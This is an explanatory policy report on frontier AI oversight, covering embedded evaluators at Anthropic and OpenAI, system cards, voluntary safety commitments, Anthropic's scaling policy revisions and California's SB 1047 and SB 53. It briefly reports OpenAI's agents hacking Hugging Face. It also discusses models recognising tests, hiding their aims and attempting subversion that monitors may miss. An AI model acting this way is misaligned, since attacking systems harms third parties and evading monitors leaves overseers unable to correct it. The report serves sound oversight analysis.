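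OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's staff finished their work at Anthropic on October 29 and published a week later. Transluce was not due to start at OpenAI until early December, so it is too soon to compare how long each company delays publication.

The most important difference may be what evaluators can report about models the public cannot use. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but are not allowed to publish results about it. They could report anything alarming to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Given Apollo's argument about internal use, the lack of public reporting is a serious gap. Transluce also wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

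Apollo's conversations with OpenAI's staff are also restricted. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

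OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is understandable, since a company has to protect its secrets and its staff's privacy. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and an employee can normally message a colleague without asking permission.

Critics could make such precise complaints because the assessors published their terms. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Outsiders will therefore be able to ask for specific terms, such as the right to publish findings on internal models, when the two organisations negotiate the larger assessment they plan for 2027.

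### Are system cards complete enough to compare?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose. They check each company against 100 indicators, on matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use, and award a point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 37 across ten companies in 2023, 58 across fourteen in 2024 and about 40 across thirteen in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

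The researchers changed the indicators and the sample between editions, so the fall in scores does not show that companies became a third more secretive. The large gap between IBM and xAI is better evidence because both faced the same questions in the same year. It suggests that companies could publish much of what they withhold.

A high transparency score does not mean that a model is safe, or even that its safety tests are good. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects its web data and explaining how website owners can block it. That information is useful, but a clear account of one laboratory test would be more useful to someone worried about biological weapons.

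Evidence from less famous models is similar. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Most of these cards describe small models that pose no catastrophic risk, so the results may not apply to frontier developers, who usually publish long documents with many test scores.

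With frontier models, the problem is more often that companies don't show how the scores support their conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually failed to explain why the results, which often looked strong, meant that a model lacked dangerous abilities. This is one analyst's judgement and not a scored study, but METR made much the same complaint about Anthropic's February 2026 report after seeing some of the private evidence.

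Companies also run different tests, so a reader can't compare Anthropic's 62.8% with a number from OpenAI. A shared format would help. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the conditions under which outside evaluators work, and Transluce plans to use it in its report on OpenAI. The standard would let readers compare how freely two evaluators worked, but not how dangerous two models are.

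### What happens when a card is late?

Three disputes from 2025 show what criticism can achieve.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the card was delayed because the release was experimental. Critics found the card sparse. In August, some 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at the Seoul summit.

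In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. A month later the company launched a web page with safety test results for a range of its models.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July without a model card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published the card in August.

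In all three cases the company eventually published something. Criticism may have sped this up, most plausibly at xAI, where the omission was glaring and people at rival laboratories complained. It is harder to credit critics for Google's card, since the company had said from the start that it would publish documentation later. In every case people were already using the model, so the documents came too late to inform the decision to release it.

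Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies to summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, which turns part of this complaint into a legal requirement. Calling a release experimental does not obviously exempt a company, and it cannot simply declare that its model is not a frontier model, because the law sets the threshold by computing power. But outsiders can seldom verify how much computing power a company used, so they will find it difficult to contradict a developer that says its model falls below the threshold.

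### Why publish if nobody has to act?

Even a detailed card published on time has the basic weakness that the company usually chooses the tests. OpenAI's agreements give evaluators some freedom within a topic. METR, for example, can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in the training run. But OpenAI chose the topics with its assessors, and it decides whether Transluce gets more access.

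Evaluation results become even less informative as models get better at recognising tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure loses much of its value once models can recognise tests, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve the problem. Rost compared six systems of AI oversight and found that disclosure was a better remedy for simple tools, such as software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, than for frontier models. But Rost rated the systems alone, and acknowledges that those for frontier models may do badly because companies designed weak rules for themselves.

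Working inside a company offers a partial answer. Apollo plans to check, among other claims, that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It can examine real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. It will also check whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A model clever enough to hide its aims from everybody would still escape detection, but it would have to behave well for much longer.

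The evaluators' dependence on the companies is a more ordinary problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can take away, and has close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties, and has worked from a research centre that also hosts some staff from AI companies. Companies don't pay METR for these assessments, but they give it free use of their models.

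METR's record partly counters the charge that it is too friendly. It told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which may be enough to deter Anthropic in quiet times but perhaps not when a finding threatens an important release.

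Supporters of publication can reply that the record may matter more later, when someone with legal powers uses it. Within two weeks, METR's November assessment had helped prompt calls for new regulation of automated AI research, NPR reported. A regulator who suspects a company of misleading the public needs a dated public statement to compare with what staff knew at the time, and a risk report provides one. Evaluators can also indicate what evidence is unpublished or who holds it, so that a court or legislature would know what to ask for. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's committee.

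Because the cards are useful to litigants, a company's lawyers have a reason to make each one vaguer than the last. A law that requires a developer to be candid is much harder to write than one that requires it to publish something. Outside evaluators who have seen the private version of a card can say when the public one leaves too much out.

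## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access because they promised to, and most of what frontier developers do for safety also began as voluntary promises. On the public evidence, the largest developers have done most of what they promised the White House in 2023, and the other signatories have done much less. Many later promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether companies have kept them.

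Companies have made four main sets of joint promises to governments:

| Promise | Companies | Main content | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Testing, security, public reporting and research | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | A published safety framework, and no release if the risk is intolerable | None |
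| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, Washington, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor that the company hires |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9, alongside 9 governments | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company promised to:

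1. have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous abilities and flaws (*red-teaming*)
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people to recognise audio and images made by AI
6. report publicly on its models' abilities, limitations and suitable uses
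7. do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, it let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without doing any of this. In September the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own best model, so that new top models from companies behind the frontier were covered too.

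Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The seventh, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

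The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Each company was scored on three questions, making 48 points available in total, so the other five must have earned about eight points between them.

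The score may mostly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models at all. But if the score reflects how well companies guard their models, it is alarming, because a thief with the weights can run a model without its developer's safeguards.

The same problem affects most of the study. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 questions. On the other 23, a company could do everything it promised and still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that companies may not be free to disclose what they have told governments or each other.

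The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its commitments, since the company's own account was enough to earn a point. OpenAI's 83% is little evidence of how carefully its managers treat warnings from staff. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face.

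It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would report on its models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to meet it. If companies reported candidly, this would help outsiders tell new work from existing practice.

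### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper than the White House commitments, which contained no promise to hold a model back. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

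But each company decided for itself what counted as an intolerable risk, and some missed the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. By that count, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not.

The graders used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their ideal framework, a company begins with a *risk tolerance*, meaning the most harm it will accept and at what probability. It then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. As an invented example, a company might promise that if a model helps novices through 30% of the steps in a weapons test, its safeguards must block 99% of attempts to get that help. If the safeguards fall short, the company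 stops. An outsider could check such a promise and would notice if the company later changed 99% to 90%.

No framework came close to the ideal. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall, which the researchers call the *peer ceiling*.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
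|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |

The ceiling is a fairer benchmark than 100%, because the remaining marks are for things that no AI developer has yet promised in full. Nuclear operators had decades of experience before they reached their present standards. But the ceiling also makes the low scores harder to excuse. The biggest gap is in deciding who is responsible, and a company can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

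Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. All of them scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. They had few specific plans for preventing loss of control and tended to describe research they hoped to do. Many also wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, which lets them reject a pause without breaking their commitment.

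Stelling and colleagues based these grades on whether a company's documents contained a commitment, not on how well the company carried it out. A careful company with a thin framework could therefore score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or slightly worse. None of the eight got more than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is unlikely to grade generously, but the top of its ranking is similar to SaferAI's.

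### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that readers cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies list and explain their changes. Anthropic has done this more than most, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good case to study.

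The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was modelled on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous germs. It required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and to resume only when the safeguards had caught up. It also promised to define the fourth level before it trained a model that reached the third.

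Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, set out more clearly which abilities would trigger which safeguards. It also doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. This seems plausible, and the company also admitted finishing one set of tests a few days late. But the new version dropped the promise to define the fourth safety level in advance.

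In spring 2025 Anthropic made two smaller revisions. The March revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two stages. The May revision narrowed the security standard for third-level models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The original standard may have been unrealistic, since it is extremely hard to stop a skilled employee who wants to steal the weights, but narrowing it just before it took effect was awkward for the company.

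Version 3.0, in February 2026, made the largest change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It said it would delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated Anthropic's own plans from the measures it thought the whole industry should take, and added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which METR has since criticised in detail.

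Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of security alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It also argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, the world might end up less safe.

That last reason follows the payoff table, in which a company that is cautious alone does worst, and it may well be correct. But the situation was much the same in September 2023, when Anthropic already had powerful rivals and no law restrained any of them. The promise to pause was valuable because it was meant to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were approaching the most worrying thresholds. On the other hand, the Risk Reports gave outsiders more to check than a promise that Anthropic might have reinterpreted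 to avoid pausing.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, but it allows such changes. SaferAI's 34% grade is for the older policy, not its replacement.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI takes account of its rivals. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses which measure risk against competitors could let standards slip across the whole industry. This could happen even if every company followed its own framework.

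Developers sometimes hold back models when the law doesn't require it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny at the time because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company under less scrutiny might be less cautious.

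### The September 2026 accord

The next day, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The text sets out four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

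1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and auditors and oversees the repairs.

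The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which did not specify who would check anything, by giving that job to particular people at each stage. It also deals with some of the worst gaps SaferAI found, in internal audit and board oversight.

The third layer required little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had already promised access to outside evaluators. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had already promised them. The accord may require more of companies that had done less, such as xAI.

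Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and said the commitments were voluntary, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump also said the companies would be policing each other. This could partly work, because rivals understand the technology and would be glad to expose a competitor. But they also share an interest in keeping standards easy to meet, and the accord gives none of them a right to inspect another.

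In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

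Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but they will find it harder to judge what the auditor does. The companies have not agreed on a date by which auditors must finish, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results. The auditor reports to the company that pays it. If the auditor finds that the controls don't work, the accord relies on the board to fix them.

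The accord therefore assigns a duty to named parties and provides a partial way to check compliance, but it gives no authority the power to investigate and sets no penalty for breach. The task force can ask questions, and an administration has many ways to make trouble for a company that displeases it. This informal pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, so it is a poor substitute for a fine that applies to everyone.

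*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, nevertheless calls the commitment in many ways a positive step and a path towards a self-regulatory standard. Rugaber and colleagues quoted critics who were less impressed, including Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

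Six weeks later, on November 9, nine companies signed a broader promise in France, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use is new, and it is useful because OpenAI's agents caused their trouble before any public release.

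The signatories also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A company must obey binding standards anyway, and where no authority has set any, the promise does not yet require anything. The promise to support independent evaluation applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep it by carrying on as before. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the accord and the declaration. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, and neither did the American government.

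### Do promises delay laws or help to write them?

Critics of voluntary commitments suspect that companies make them to avoid legislation. Supporters think the commitments let companies test rules before legislators adopt the ones that work.

The accord is the critics' best evidence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress has not managed to pass. Johnson said that technological progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete.

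But Trump opposed such legislation before anyone signed the accord, and Congress had failed to agree on it for years. The accord may have made inaction easier without causing it. Better evidence of delay would be a bill that was gaining support but lost it after a company made a promise. The 2023 commitments do not fit that pattern either. Three months after the first companies signed, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

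Companies also continued to support some legislation after making promises. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company to do so. Curi's sources also said that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and try to make it as favourable as possible. A company with that aim would want its own framework to become the model for the law, so the supporters' account could be true even if no one had good motives.

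Their strongest evidence is that California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice both call for safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. Legislators could therefore build on an existing idea, knowing that companies could produce the documents. When companies objected, legislators could point out that the largest ones already did so.

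Companies had shown that they could publish a framework, which is much easier than obeying one when it is expensive, so they had not really tested the language. California's SB 53 copied the form of these voluntary promises and much of their vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a company's framework under the law. An attorney general who sued over a phrase like "as appropriate" would have to persuade a judge that the company had violated a standard it never defined.

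So far, the US federal government has mostly used voluntary commitments in place of a law, while California and the European Union have used them as a starting point for laws. The difference probably depends more on what each government already wanted than on the content of the commitments. Rost treats these commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable models in practice. If that is right, delaying legislation is harmful even if the commitments don't cause the delay.

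The accord could still become a draft for legislation, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps". A legislature that did so would have to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what records the auditor may see, whether the public can read the findings, and what penalty a company faces if it refuses to cooperate. The companies left all of these points open, and they are the ones on which companies and legislators are most likely to disagree.

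## How did California's vetoed bill lead to state laws on frontier AI?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that specified who could audit a frontier AI developer, which records the auditor could see and how much a company would pay for breaking the rules. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a much milder bill, also by Wiener. New York and Illinois have since adopted their own versions of the milder law, and some members of Congress want to override all three.

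### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent *critical harms*, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

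Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test it for dangerous abilities and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

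The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm. Courts use this standard in negligence cases, where they ask whether a sensible person would have taken a precaution that the defendant skipped. Judges could have considered, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This comparison would have counted against a company much less careful than its rivals, but would have been little use if the whole industry was careless.

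From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the attorney general could have requested the full version. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

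In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's co-sponsors included Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the group that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. SB 1047 went much further than that statement by proposing rules that officials could enforce.

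Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Meta also opposed it, and Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open-source models that small companies depend on and "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

Meta's complaint about standards was valid. There was no agreed test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a developer could not know in advance what a judge would consider reasonable. The complaint about open-source models was weaker, at least against the version that passed. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, but the final text only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled.

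The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators had also made concessions before the final votes. They dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' compliance, and no longer required companies to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic had asked them to drop the division. But not all the changes favoured the companies, since the same amendments brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

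### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a company was using a model for critical decisions or for something basic. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI's abilities and risks were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

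These reasons are hard to reconcile with Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later. His objection that SB 1047 focused too much on the biggest models would apply equally to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and places most of its duties only on large developers. SB 53 also takes no more account of how a company uses its model than SB 1047 did.

One reasonable explanation for the two decisions is that a crude threshold does more damage in a law that can ban a product than in one that mostly requires companies to publish documents. SB 53 also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. But a less flattering explanation fits at least as well: Newsom cared more about the burden on a big local industry than about the threshold. Early in his veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

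### How much did the working group change?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help California find workable rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the bill's critics could not easily call the group biased against them.

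The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify" but did not endorse any bill. Singer and colleagues explain that companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, but it also makes them disclose their evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. Legislators can later use this evidence to write better rules. The group also found that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft, which gave Newsom some of the empirical support he had asked for.

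SB 53 began as a small bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On July 9, three weeks after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

The timing suggests that the working group mattered, but these duties were already in SB 1047, which would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and report incidents. The group probably picked out the parts of the old bill that a cautious governor could accept and gave him a reason to change his mind. That is still a lot of influence, of the kind Haas attributed to experts when politicians are uncertain.

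Haas also noted that experts gain lasting influence by taking government posts. Michael Chen, one of Singer's co-authors, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports companies must file under SB 53. Cuéllar, by contrast, now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that must file them.

### Comparing the two bills

Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, 2025 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as good for both innovation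 and safety.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Release allowed, with a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Cyberattacks covered | Includes attacks by people following a model's precise instructions | Only attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
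| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Computing providers | Must identify very large customers | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
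| Other remedies for the attorney general | Court orders, damages and punitive damages | None in the act |

Legislators dropped audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly's analysis of the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener's July version already included the 15-day deadline, though under that version companies would have reported to the attorney general.

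It is less clear who was responsible for the biggest change, dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models. OpenAI and Meta had fought an earlier bill that contained the ban, and Newsom had vetoed that bill. Wiener then left the ban out of SB 53 from the start, so no company had to lobby to remove it.

The incident reporting rules also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under SB 53, such a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury, and by then a warning may come too late to do much good.

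### How SB 53 works

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer must cover in its framework. They include how it sets danger thresholds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers can include these facts in a system card, along with the risk summaries that large developers must add, so companies that already publish good system cards have little extra to write.

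Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

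The Office of Emergency Services must review all developers' incident reports. When lives are at risk, the 24-hour warning goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. A campaigner who suspects that a company hid an incident therefore cannot look up whether it filed a report.

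The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or violating its own framework. The act does not let the attorney general ask a judge to halt a release, but other California laws still apply, and some may offer stronger remedies.

SB 1047 was stronger than SB 53 on every part of the four-part test of an enforceable rule except clarity. Its duty concerned how dangerous the model was, auditors would have checked compliance, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted protocols. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions but does not say that the attorney general can see them. SB 53 is clearer because a company can tell whether it has published a framework, as SB 53 requires, much more easily than whether it has taken reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have required.

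### Does a $1 million fine deter anyone?

A fine deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it (pF) is greater than the gain from breaking the rule, as in the earlier example of two racing companies.

Suppose a developer's framework requires another week of tests before a model's release. The company's existing products would keep selling, so assume the delay would cost it only 1% of a week's revenue. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to make skipping the tests unprofitable.

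| Annual revenue | Gain from skipping the tests | Chance of a $1 million fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $96,000 | About 10% |
| $5 billion | $960,000 | About 96% |
| $50 billion | $9.6 million | No chance is high enough |

The bottom row shows a company roughly the size of the leading developers in 2026, which takes in about $1 million every ten minutes. Even if it were certain to pay the fine, it would be $8.6 million better off skipping the tests. SB 53's penalty is therefore a serious threat to the smallest companies it covers but almost no threat to the biggest, which usually have the most capable models.

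The attorney general might be able to count several violations. At $9.6 million, ten violations would be enough if the company was certain to lose, and twenty if it had an even chance of losing. But the act does not explain how to count violations, and a company would argue that skipping one round of tests was a single violation.

The fine is much better at enforcing the duty to publish. Skipping a report might save a company $200,000 in staff time, but anyone can check whether the report is on its website. The company would almost certainly be caught, so a $1 million fine is enough to deter it. SB 53 can therefore make companies publish frameworks, but the fine gives them little reason to follow those frameworks when doing so is expensive, and some reason to keep them vague.

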